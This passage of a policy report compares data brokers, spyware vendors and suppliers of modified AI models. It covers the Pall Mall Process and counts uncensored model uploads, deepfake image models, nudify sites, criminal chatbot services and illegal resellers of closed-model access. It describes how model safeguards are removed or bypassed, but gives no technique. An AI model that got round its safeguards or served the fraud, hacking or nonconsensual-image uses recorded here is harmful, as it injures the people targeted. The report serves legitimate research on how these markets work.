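California's penalties are smaller but clearer, because a broker either registered on time or did not. CalPrivacy's board issued five decisions under the Delete Act in the first eight months of 2026, covering six companies, according to CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*. One was against an Iowa broker that had allegedly failed to register and had asked people for unnecessary information before letting them opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory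 Heat On Data Brokers* reported that a Virginia broker that registered late agreed to pay $36,400. That equals the standard fine for 182 days.

The companies on the list include Clarivate, a large information company, and a decision in December 2025 named S&P Global, best known for credit ratings and share indices. A large company may miss a deadline by accident, and the Delete Act penalises honest mistakes as well as deliberate lies. A Delete Act fine is therefore weak evidence that a firm was willing to break rules when doing so was profitable, even if the firm meets this report's strict definition of a rule-breaker.

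A run of fines does not show that brokers are getting worse, either. CalPrivacy has carried out sweeps for unregistered brokers, and more searching produces more cases, as with the two countries whose inspectors caught different shares of offenders. In September 2026 it warned that it had also seen false information in registrations. Gueorguieva and colleagues had already found signs of unreliable reporting when they compared brokers' websites with the 2026 register. The request figures should have been identical, but matched for only 27 of 457 brokers.

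The largest recent penalty went to a firm outside the data trade. In November 2026 the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million under California's general privacy law, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The fine shows that companies with millions of customers also break privacy rules, though fines under different laws are a poor measure of who behaves worst.

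Regular audits could eventually replace some of this guesswork. The Delete Act requires every broker to have an outside audit every three years from 2028. *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers* (Appel, 2026) reports that CalPrivacy has proposed that brokers hire outside auditors to check whether they obey the opt-out rule. If brokers can choose their auditors as well as pay them, auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as garages that test their own customers' cars.

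### A cheaper trade than spyware

A spyware contract can be worth millions, while the Duke researchers could buy a list of soldiers for less than the price of a good laptop. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention that a week of data on visits to a Planned Parenthood clinic sold for $160. A data broker can therefore have thousands of customers, and checking each one properly may cost more than the sale is worth. Spyware vendors don't have this excuse, because they have few customers and usually train them themselves.

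American data brokers have much less reason than spyware vendors to sell through foreign subsidiaries or intermediaries, because most of what they might want to sell is legal at home. The lack of movement among brokers therefore does not mean that they are indifferent to regulation. If Congress banned most sales of location data, some might well leave, and only then could researchers use their earlier records to test properly whether rule-breaking firms are the ones drawn to looser markets.

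For now, nearly 95 per cent of the brokers that received the Irvine team's requests have an American address. Foreign brokers may be less likely to register, so the true American share could be lower. But a federal law would still directly cover most of the known trade, whereas spyware controls require dozens of governments to agree.

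## Voluntary codes and vendor vetting

A binding spyware treaty would need the agreement of governments that sell these tools and many more that use them. Britain and France have tried a quicker approach by asking governments and companies to accept voluntary rules. If the rules work, careful vendors will win business from careless ones, and the market will keep rule-breaking firms out without a new law.

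### The Pall Mall Process

The two countries launched the Pall Mall Process at a conference in London in February 2024. It covers spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers for hire, but not the tools that governments develop themselves. Its organisers do not want to end the trade. In its founding declaration, the Pall Mall Process (2024) recognised a need for "legitimate and responsible development and use" of hacking tools. At a discussion in Washington in January 2026, a foreign official said "We do want that marketplace", according to CyberScoop's *Industry, government, nonprofits weigh voluntary rules for commercial hacking tools*.

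A second conference, in Paris in April 2025, produced a code of practice for states. Its four pillars are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency, and it recommends steps such as banning vendors that behave illegally, according to CyberScoop's *Voluntary ‘Pall Mall Process’ seeks to curb spyware abuses*. Twenty-one governments signed at first, and the total is now 27. The code is not binding and has no way to hold governments to their commitments.

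Guidelines for industry followed on 11 November 2026. They also have four pillars, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026): compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management, and monitoring of compliance. Under the guidelines, companies that make, sell or finance hacking tools should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards and watch for abuse. They should stop sales and support if serious misuse is a credible risk, and "consider" remedies for victims. A company that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Any pressure has to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

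Only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed the guidelines, among them Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. American support could matter a great deal if the government applies the guidelines to its own purchases. But eleven months earlier, the same administration had lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, so vendors may doubt that it will.

Human rights groups wanted stronger rules. Access Now had pushed for stricter checks on customers and for mandatory kill switches, which let a vendor shut down a customer's spyware remotely. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre told Starks that the guidelines fall short and called for binding purchasing conditions and enforceable law. In *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, makes the more basic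 objection that the whole process encourages governments to treat spyware as normal.

### The screening test

A voluntary code separates careful vendors from careless ones only if joining costs the careless ones more. Suppose that joining brings a vendor extra business worth *v* and that the paperwork costs *c*. A careful vendor already turns away abusive customers, so it pays only *c*. A careless vendor can join and give up its abusive customers, which costs it a further *L*, or it can join and carry on as before. If it carries on, it has a chance *q* of exposure and then pays a penalty *X*, such as losing government contracts. It will choose the cheaper option, so only careful vendors join if

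*c* < *v* < *c* + min(*L*, *q* × *X*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The table shows some invented cases in which *L* is 5.

| Code | Value of joining | Cost to careful vendor | Cost to careless vendor | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 2 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Checks expose one cheat in ten, penalty of 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | Both |
| Checks expose half of cheats, penalty of 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Careful vendor only |
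| Same checks, but paperwork costs 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Neither |
| Checks expose half of cheats, penalty of 12 | 7 | 1 | 6 | Both, and the careless vendor reforms |

If a voluntary code has no checks, joining is as easy for careless vendors as for careful ones, so buyers cannot use membership to tell them apart. Heavy paperwork does not help, because it puts off careful vendors too. When checks could expose careless vendors, the code changes how they behave, because they lose less by dropping abusive customers than by risking exposure.

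Joining may also be worth more to a vendor with a bad reputation. Similarly, TRUSTe's privacy seal was more common on untrustworthy websites than on trustworthy ones. If the careless vendor in the third case valued membership at 4 instead of 2, it would join and keep cheating.

NSO Group has already tried to benefit in this way. In late 2025 Britain and France used a questionnaire to invite views on good industry practice. The UK government warned in *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices* (2025) that a reply would not count as a commitment or membership. NSO replied, and in January 2026 it presented its reply as evidence of responsible governance, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. French and British officials said they had not invited the company to take part. A certificate would be much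 more useful to NSO as publicity than a completed questionnaire.

### Testing the four pillars

The compliance pillar does the least to distinguish responsible vendors from the rest. Companies must obey export law whether or not they endorse any guidelines, and a firm willing to break the law would readily promise to obey it. A vendor can also keep that promise while selling to abusive customers, if its government licenses the sales. The pillar also covers norms, which could be stricter than the law, but governments still disagree about what responsible use means in practice.

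Due diligence has more potential, because a vendor that vets its customers properly will lose some of them, and this loss is *L* in the test. But outsiders rarely learn which customers a vendor has refused. NSO's earlier annual reports gave figures for customers it had turned down or dropped over abuse, while its January 2026 report omitted both these figures and the total number of customers. Publishing such figures in an auditable form would raise *q* without burdening a careful vendor much.

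A written risk assessment costs a careless vendor no more than a careful one. Technical controls are more promising. Abusive customers will probably pay less for spyware that the vendor can switch off, so if a kill switch were mandatory, careless vendors would lose sales that careful ones never had. An inspector could also test whether the switch works. The vendor would still have to be willing to use it, but could no longer claim that it had no way to stop an abuse.

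Independent monitoring could make the other three pillars work, but a vendor that watches its own customers has little reason to report what it finds. The rule about stopping sales and support would cost a careless vendor the most, but the vendor will usually be the first to judge whether a risk of misuse is credible. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that governments also lack a clear system for reporting what they have done.

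### The vendors that stayed away

The screening test depends on vendors signing something, but only governments have endorsed the guidelines, so a buyer has no list of member companies to consult. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta joined the wider process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*, but they are more often spyware's targets than its suppliers. Participants also included NCC Group, YesWeHack and Thales. Critics told The Record that the vendors causing concern had not taken part.

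The 2025 consultation reached more of the industry, drawing 68 responses, 27 of them from private companies in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. According to a summary that Panagiotopoulos saw, vetting customers and disclosing owners are important but unevenly practised. The differences reflected companies' size and maturity as well as their commitment, so a small vendor with poor paperwork is not necessarily careless.

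Several countries with spyware industries have stayed out too. Israel and India, which together have more than a third of the spyware makers on SIPRI's map, were still not participating in July 2026, but Italy, another large producer, endorsed the guidelines.

Participants at the Washington discussion disagreed about how to treat companies that have behaved badly. The foreign official worried that such companies would use the rules to "launder irresponsible behavior". Another participant wanted low barriers and no punishment for past conduct, so that offenders would come back and improve. Easy admission makes membership useless as a sign of good conduct, but a vendor that is permanently banned has nothing to gain from reform. Amnesty International's Elina Castillo Jiménez favours keeping out companies with records like NSO's until they show they have changed. Diplomats have since told Panagiotopoulos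 that they will not consult companies that are under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating countries.

Vendors also had doubts. One participant said they had not yet heard "anything that makes me want to do any of this". Another conceded that selling to countries outside the code might be more profitable, but argued that vendors inside it could earn a living without contributing to anyone's persecution. A third suggested that governments streamline their purchasing so that a vendor could sell to several of them at once. In the test's terms, this would raise *v* and lower *c*, which would appeal to careful vendors without making cheating safer.

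### Conditions on government purchases

The Carnegie Endowment points out that the United States has relied more on sanctions, export controls, visa restrictions and limits on its own purchases than on general principles. President Biden's Executive Order 14093 (March 2023) bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the government or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor has removed the risk, for instance by cancelling the contracts that caused it. A careless vendor therefore has to give up some customers to sell to federal agencies, which is the kind of loss the screening test requires.

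The order's best-known use was in 2024, when officials paused Paragon's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement to review it. They reactivated the contract in 2025. The order was still in force then, but it is unclear whether it still was in late 2026. The order does not cover state and local police, and agency heads can grant temporary waivers. It also does not require agencies to publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot count the vendors that failed or track what happened to them.

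No vendor is known to have closed because of the order. The evidence that purchasing conditions work comes from vendors' efforts to win American business, but those efforts are ambiguous because a vendor can either drop an abusive customer to satisfy an American agency or hire lobbyists. For a vendor considering lobbying, *X* depends on how likely officials are to give in.

Other governments could strengthen the incentive by setting the same conditions. Clingendael's *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side* argues for starting with government buyers, and researchers at Chatham House want states to follow consistent policies as customers, investors and regulators. If a government signs the code while its police buy from a vendor with an abusive record, other buyers' restraint has less effect.

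Shared conditions might only divide the market, however. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* predicts that some vendors will serve the countries that signed the code and others will serve buyers likely to abuse the tools. This resembles the effect of a valuable licence in the entry model, where every firm left in the loose country broke the rules but there were fewer of them. Abuse would fall only if the vendors still serving likely abusers could not expand to replace those that left. Recorded Future also found that signatories were already more likely than other countries to have strong oversight of government surveillance, so a later comparison of the two groups could make the code look effective even if it had changed nothing.

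### Owners, suppliers and brokers

The Atlantic Council's 2024 edition of *Mythical Beasts* proposed a "know your vendor" rule that would require spyware companies to disclose their suppliers and investors to governments. It also recommended publicly searchable company registers with verified data. A vendor with ordinary investors would lose little by naming them, while one backed by a sanctioned businessman could lose a contract. The rule would pass the screening test if officials checked the disclosures. In Cyprus, one of Dilian's companies left its owner's name out of audited accounts despite local disclosure standards.

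Nobody has shown that disclosure changes which spyware vendors survive. Graham and colleagues compare the spyware trade with diamonds, critical minerals and other industries in which intermediaries handle much of the business. These industries are already subject, to some degree, to rules that require firms to identify their customers and owners and document where goods came from, but the researchers find a general lack of reporting by vendors and intermediaries.

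Governments could also certify brokers and resellers, and buy only from those that record where each exploit came from and who received it. Graham and colleagues consider intermediaries good targets for stricter checks, because vendors depend on their contacts and services. The 2025 code for states mentions resellers, distributors, brokers and system integrators, but the US State Department's 2023 principles on surveillance technology do not name them.

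Certification would be hard to apply to a one-person business that runs on private contacts. A vendor that owns its reseller could also set up a new one whenever an official withdrew the reseller's certificate. The certificate would have to follow the people and owners behind a company, as American stockbrokers' registration numbers do. Even with those numbers, the main effect of FINRA's tighter rules was to move high-risk brokers into insurance. Exploit brokers who sell to governments that don't ask for certificates would have even less reason to leave the business.

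### When a vendor is sold or leaves

The Atlantic Council also wanted an automatic review whenever a vendor's ownership changes, and rules that make it harder for vendors to leave a country, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Vendors' Nebulous Ecosystem Helps Them Evade Sanctions*. A review would have let officials set conditions on the 2025 sales of NSO and Candiru to American investors, such as providing a list of customers or agreeing to keep records for investigators.

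Exit rules act like the moving costs in the entry model, but they also apply to honest firms, so a new vendor might avoid registering in a country it couldn't easily leave. A narrower rule would let a vendor leave but keep it answerable for its earlier exports, as FINRA keeps former brokers answerable for their earlier conduct for at least two years. This rule would place almost no burden on a vendor with a clean record.

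There is no good evidence on either voluntary codes or vendor vetting. Sanctions, a harsher measure, have had mixed results. Activity linked to Intellexa's Predator spyware fell after the American sanctions of 2024, but in September of that year Recorded Future reported that Predator's infrastructure had reappeared with an extra layer to hide its customers. Part of the apparent fall may therefore have been activity that researchers didn't detect.

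### The case for voluntary rules

Supporters of the Pall Mall Process can point out that it produced two agreed texts in less than three years, whereas any one member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, can block a change to the control lists. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that earlier diplomatic efforts on cybersecurity had gathered many states and achieved little. She sees an advantage in starting with a small group of like-minded governments and a narrow problem.

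Voluntary rules can also cover people whom export licensing does not, such as investors, foreign brokers and hackers for hire who never ship a product. Britain and France have held events in the Western Balkans, Southeast Asia and Latin America to recruit more governments. A country with no licensing office can adopt the principles before it has the staff to enforce a law.

Security researchers have a further reason to prefer this approach. They often use the same techniques as spyware makers to find flaws so that companies can fix them, and a badly drafted law could require them to get a licence before sending colleagues in other countries the code that demonstrates a flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wants the rules to protect this work from restrictive licensing. In RUSI's *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*, Kat Sommer also stresses legitimate uses,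 and describes the companies still to be reached as an "unengaged" minority. They may be a minority of the whole security industry, but they include the vendors that governments most need to reach.

The codes may also help lead to legislation. Paulus says that drafting the first one started new debates inside governments. States that support it have committed to using export controls, and Bromley and Brockmann wrote their guide to help them do so. A government can also act before any legislation passes by writing the industry guidelines into its next spyware contract, with the right to inspect the vendor's records and to cancel the deal if the vendor breaks the guidelines.

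## Who supplies modified and resold AI models

Rules for spyware are usually designed for a named vendor with a contract and a few customers. An AI model without safeguards may come from a hobbyist who gives it away, so there is no sale to license and perhaps no firm to vet. Other suppliers charge, including websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes and people who resell access to closed models, which run only on servers their developers control.

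### Five kinds of supplier

| Supplier | What it provides | Rules that apply to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as Meta or Alibaba | Open-weight models, usually trained to refuse harmful requests | General law and, for the largest, new laws on frontier developers |
| Uploader | Fine-tuned versions, or compressed copies that run on a home computer | The developer's licence, the host's terms and criminal law |
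| Host, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | A public site for sharing models | Legal duties to remove unlawful material; it writes its own terms |
| Paid service | A website or app built on a model | Model licences, criminal law, and rules on age checks and intimate images |
| Reseller | Access to closed models | The AI company's terms, and criminal law if it gets access by fraud |

A model licence comes from a company rather than a government, so breaking one is a private matter unless the developer sues. Such a breach is therefore weaker evidence than an export licence violation that a firm would break the law. A breach of site terms is weaker evidence still, because a host can delete a file without convincing a court.

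Criminal law tends to cover people who misuse a model before it covers the model's supplier. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that governments had mostly restricted sharing fake intimate images and had done little about the models that make them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that recent British laws cover making such images as well as sharing them.

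One company can be several kinds of supplier at once. Venice.ai paid the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of models that rarely refuse requests, to make a version for the company. Venice.ai sells access to that version and to more than 100 other models, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a map of the trade by the security research group 10a Labs, reports that uploaders have since made 73 copies of the Venice.ai version. This doesn't show that Venice.ai broke a rule.

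### Counting modified language models

Three research teams have counted models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, that refuse fewer requests than usual. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched model names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with a small set of known examples and traced the models related to them. 10a Labs searched by keyword, then used an AI model to sort the results.

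| Count | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, to March 2025 | 11,598 models | Includes models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj, to September 2025 | 8,608 models from 1,303 accounts | Keywords included "roleplay", which need not mean fewer refusals |
| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies | No human check of the AI model's sorting |

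Most of these files are repackaged versions of other people's work. Compressed copies make up about 70 per cent of 10a Labs' count and 75 per cent of Lin and colleagues'. There are therefore far fewer distinct modified models than files in either count.

Hugging Face held more than 2 million models when Sokhansanj counted, so the 8,608 modified to refuse less were about 0.4 per cent of the total. That total includes speech and image models and unaltered originals. Nobody has measured the share among fine-tuned language models alone, but it is probably higher. The 8,608 had at least 43 million downloads in all, only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular Alibaba model.

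Sokhansanj tested whether the labels were accurate by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 80 per cent of the requests, compared with 19 per cent for the ordinary models. Without one poorly safeguarded DeepSeek model, the ordinary models' average would have been about 14 per cent. The 20 modified models were mostly large, recent ones from different families, so the typical modified model may behave differently.

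10a Labs found at least 1,055 people or groups who alter models, 61 per cent of whom had published only one. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of these accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs argues that such removals do little, because other accounts hold copies of the same models. That is plausible, but testing it would require a second search to count how many of the 936 are still available elsewhere.

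The number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338 after a tool that automated the work came out in late 2025. Roughly 54 per cent of the newer models are attributed to the tool. The remaining 155 or so a month were made in other ways, or by people who did not say they had used the tool. Because the technology changed so abruptly, simply comparing uploads before and after that winter would be a poor test of any law that took effect at the time.

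Uploaders do not seem to choose models based on the laws of the country where the models were developed. The share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this increase to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models, and found that several of the most active uploaders still worked mainly with Western models.

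### Lawful reasons to reduce refusals

Lin and colleagues found 413 models whose descriptions mentioned offensive cybersecurity, 390 that mentioned medical advice or anatomy, and 2,369 for adult storytelling. They classed all of these as "malicious functionalities", although many of the uses are legal. A security tester may need working attack code to check a client's defences, and an ordinary model may refuse to write it. A doctor may want to know how much of a drug is fatal, and a novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer.

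Some people modify models to remove political censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a DeepSeek model refused topics in a pattern that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. R1-1776, a version altered by the American company Perplexity, largely did not refuse these topics, although some refusals returned when the researchers tested it in compressed form. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat also refused selectively, most often when asked about Russian-born figures.

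R1-1776 also appears in Lin and colleagues' list of uncensored models, where it has the second-highest number of "likes". Sokhansanj's unsafe requests included one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which would break Chinese rules but is legal in most democracies. A count of models that refuse fewer requests therefore includes tools for dissidents as well as criminals, so it is a poor measure of how many suppliers are willing to break the law.

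The apps people build with the models are better evidence of their intentions, but the results vary widely. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review apps on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They judged 14 of 229 (6 per cent) to be designed for malicious services, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs later classed 411 of 1,643 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. The trade may have got worse, but the teams also used different definitions, and 10a Labs again relied on automated sorting.

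### Deepfake models and the choice of host

Image models are a better test of whether suppliers seek out permissive hosts. Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined 15,349 versions of two open-weight image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on two sites. They labelled by hand whether each version was meant to produce deepfakes, defined as realistic images of identifiable people made without consent.

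| Deepfake models among those examined | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion versions | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux versions | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
| Both | 197 of 5,158 (4%) | 1,884 of 10,191 (18%) |

At the time, Hugging Face's terms banned content that showed people without their consent. Civitai allowed models of real people as long as the images on its site did not show them suggestively. Deepfake models were nearly five times as common on Civitai, as a selection effect predicts. However, Civitai is popular with people who make images for fun, and it let uploaders label a model "Celebrity" so that others could find it. The researchers also used different download thresholds for the two sites and counted only small add-on models on Civitai.

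Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" across Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total. In their detailed sample, 96 per cent of the deepfake models depicted women, and one person depicted by a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A separate survey, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), found that 33,804 of 221,304 items on the site (15 per cent) imitated real people.

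Money does not explain most of this activity. The "Celebrity" models had earned a total of about $1,500 in tips, or roughly 4 cents per model. Some uploaders may have earned more elsewhere, but many seem to do it for pleasure, status or spite. A fine set to cancel a firm's profit would not deter these uploaders in the way the entry model assumes, because their *b* is not mainly financial.

Civitai then banned deepfakes of real people. Investigators estimate that about 5,000 of the 33,804 models, or about 15 per cent, moved to Hugging Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. The rest may have gone to other sites or private collections, or disappeared.

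The models moved to Hugging Face even though its written rules had been the stricter of the two. The site relies mainly on users to report violations, so a ban it seldom enforced may have mattered less than its wording suggests. It is also unclear who moved the models. Anyone who had downloaded one could upload it again, so the 5,000 files don't show how many banned uploaders changed hosts.

Other hosts also copy models without the uploader's help. Lin and colleagues found a third of their 11,598 models on at least one of five other sites, which said they had copied them directly from Hugging Face. One was ModelScope, a Chinese site with 1,670 of the models, although Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. These copies seem to come from hosts competing for visitors rather than suppliers trying to escape a ban.

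Hosts can enforce a rule when they prioritize it. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for producing realistic images of children. They searched only public models, so they could not rule out that such models had moved to private groups.

### Nudify services

Nudify services use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Some articles advertise the tools as a way to undress women, then advise readers to use only their own photos or photos of people who have agreed. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban because the function "serves no good purpose", according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

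The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, identified 181 such sites in March 2026. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, though this total probably counts people once for each site they used. In 2023 the research company Graphika found 34 providers with 24 million visitors in a month. The institute concludes that the market has grown, but its list also included face-swapping and photo-editing tools that lacked safeguards.

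Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reports in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* that ten leading sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025. The institute's top ten averaged about 54 million visits a month that winter. Traffic could hardly have grown fivefold so quickly, so most of the gap is probably because the two groups counted different tools. In July 2025, Indicator estimated that the trade might be worth up to $36 million a year. Some services charge as little as $1 an image.

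Apparent rule-breaking is common. The institute could open 163 of the 181 sites from Britain on 1 April 2026, and only two of them verified that users were adults. Another 61 asked users to click "yes", and 100 did nothing. Britain has required strong age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025, so if that duty covers all 163 sites, 99 per cent were breaching it. With almost no compliant sites for comparison, the figure cannot show whether lawbreakers entered the market or ordinary operators became careless after joining it.

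Operators have prepared for bans. The institute found that many sites belong to a smaller number of connected groups, which share hosting and branding and spread their business across countries, which helps them avoid enforcement. Patane's Graphika investigation, *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, describes 20 Facebook pages advertising ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to websites with the same format. An operator with ten addresses can stay in business after one is shut down.

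Patane also found about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or fake, that had promoted one service since April 2025. They were still posting in February 2026, although researchers had publicly described the network twice by then. Facebook's owner, Meta, promised a crackdown on nudify ads in June 2025, but Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 that year. Some of the later ads led to services that apparently did not work, so swindlers seem to have entered this market too, as they did on the underground forums that Campobasso and colleagues studied.

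Clothoff, one of the best-known services, has survived repeated exposure. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked it to a loose network of similar sites and found that it had disguised its sales on an online marketplace as downloads for computer games. The marketplace suspended the sellers, but Clothoff's main address still had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Visits to the ten leading sites rose by only 4 per cent in six months, so Clothoff may have taken some of its new visitors from rivals.

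The companies connected with those disguised sales came from several countries, including the United States and New Zealand, neither of which is an obvious haven for lawbreakers. A respectable address may have helped the sellers pass a payment company's checks, much as FinFisher allegedly used a Bulgarian company to disguise its Turkish sale. One nudify site with more than a million monthly visitors recruits "dealers" to take customers' payments through their personal accounts, and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. These dealers act as intermediaries, as brokers and resellers do for spyware vendors.

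Lawsuits have had some effect. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites. By February 2026 his office had served papers on eight defendants, two had settled, and the city expected at least three more companies to lose by default. Eleven sites had closed, at least in California, though some may still serve users elsewhere. Nobody appears to have counted how many of these operators opened new sites.

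Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, concluded in July 2025 that some services had shut down but the industry had adapted. Later evidence supports this conclusion. It shows that services survive bans, which is one part of a selection effect, but not whether their operators had worse records than other website owners when they started.

### Paid chat services and the criminal market

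The first criminal services built on language models appeared soon after ChatGPT. *Malla* (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums from November 2022 to October 2023 and found 14 such services, which sold help with tasks such as writing malicious code. Some ran on open models without safeguards, while others bypassed the safeguards of ordinary models.

Criminals have since had less need to pay a specialist. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users told newcomers how to build their own instead of paying for services such as WormGPT. This suggests that free models are replacing some paid services. But the two studies searched different sites for different terms, so comparing them does not show how far the paid trade has shrunk.

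Some suppliers operate openly. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 of 853 web applications advertising uncensored services used open models without safeguards. Of these 52, 37 offered sexual role-play, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered both. The true total is probably higher than 52, because the researchers could identify the underlying models for only 65 of the 188 most likely candidates.

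Lin and colleagues judged that 25 of the 52 services were using a model commercially against the terms of its licence. This is the closest thing to a measured rate of rule-breaking among firms in this market, but the rules are private licence terms and no court has ruled on the cases. The figure would support the idea that this market attracts rule-breaking firms only if ordinary AI services broke such licences less often. Small companies may also misread a licence, or assume that a model anyone can download is free to use for any purpose.

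Muah.AI, a role-play service in the study, changed its models' names to ones that hid their origin. Subscriptions cost from $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and the more expensive ones included OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model. Of the 52 services in the study, 71 per cent also offered models that were closed or still had safeguards. Customers cannot tell from a service's list of models whether the AI company has authorised it to resell them.

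### Resold access to closed models

Resale can be legal. OpenRouter, for example, is a large service that lets customers use many companies' models through one account. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 it offered in October 2025. A well-known reseller that has contracts with big AI companies has a lot of lawful business to lose, which corresponds to a high *r* in the entry model.

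Illegal resellers are much harder to study. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). (An API lets other software use a model.) The agency added that the tools exploited known weaknesses and gave attackers no new capability. Much of the hacking software was originally meant for testing defences, so this trade also relies partly on lawful security work.

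If attackers can use either an open model or a resold account for a closed one, as the agency's warning suggests, then closing accounts or removing open models may push them to the other route. How often they switch depends on how much better the closed models are for the job. The warning is good evidence that both routes are in use, since the agency hears from organisations that have been attacked, but it does not measure the share of attacks that relied on each.

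It also cannot show whether the same resellers return after a ban. AI companies are best placed to find out, because they can compare payment details, contact information and patterns of use across closed and new accounts. A useful figure would be the share of closed accounts whose owners return within, say, six months, with an estimate of how many returning owners the company fails to recognise. The number of accounts closed would be a poorer guide, like the number of fines for data brokers in California.

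### Matching accounts to people

Unlike American stockbrokers, uploaders of AI models have no registration numbers and need not give their names. Sokhansanj could only tentatively link TheBloke, once a leading supplier of compressed models, to a company in Britain. An account may not correspond to one person, since people can run several accounts or share one. The largest account in 10a Labs' count describes itself as a team, although Sokhansanj thought it looked like one contributor.

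Hosts could study this better using their private records. Hugging Face could check whether accounts that publish modified models had previously had more files removed than accounts of the same age that publish ordinary ones. Civitai could give Hugging Face a list of uploaders who lost models in the deepfake ban, in a form that hides their identities, to see how many reappeared there. Nobody appears to have published either comparison. A fair comparison would have to separate people whose models broke the law from people who only wanted a chatbot that would discuss restricted topics such as Taiwan.

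## What the earlier markets predict for AI

The markets for spyware, financial advice and personal data suggest four predictions about how AI suppliers will behave. Each could be wrong, and the table gives an observation that would count against it.

| Prediction | Earlier case | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Barred sellers return under new names | Hacking Team's business survived as Memento Labs | Barred suppliers open new accounts no more often than similar suppliers who left by choice |
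| Sales pass through intermediaries and permissive hosts | Mexican resellers sold NSO Group's Pegasus | When one host or country tightens its rules, supply falls there and does not rise elsewhere |
| Well-known firms also break rules where checks are weak | Epsilon sold data to postal fraudsters for nine years | Random audits find that large AI companies obey unchecked rules as well as checked ones |
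| Stricter rules on large developers leave a worse average among suppliers outside the rules | High-risk American brokers moved into insurance | Suppliers outside the rules are no worse, on average, after the rules take effect than before |

The comparison with suppliers who left by choice matters because many people open second accounts for innocent reasons. Hosts will also miss some returns. If a host recognises one returning supplier in five and finds that 8 of the 100 suppliers it barred have returned, about 40 came back.

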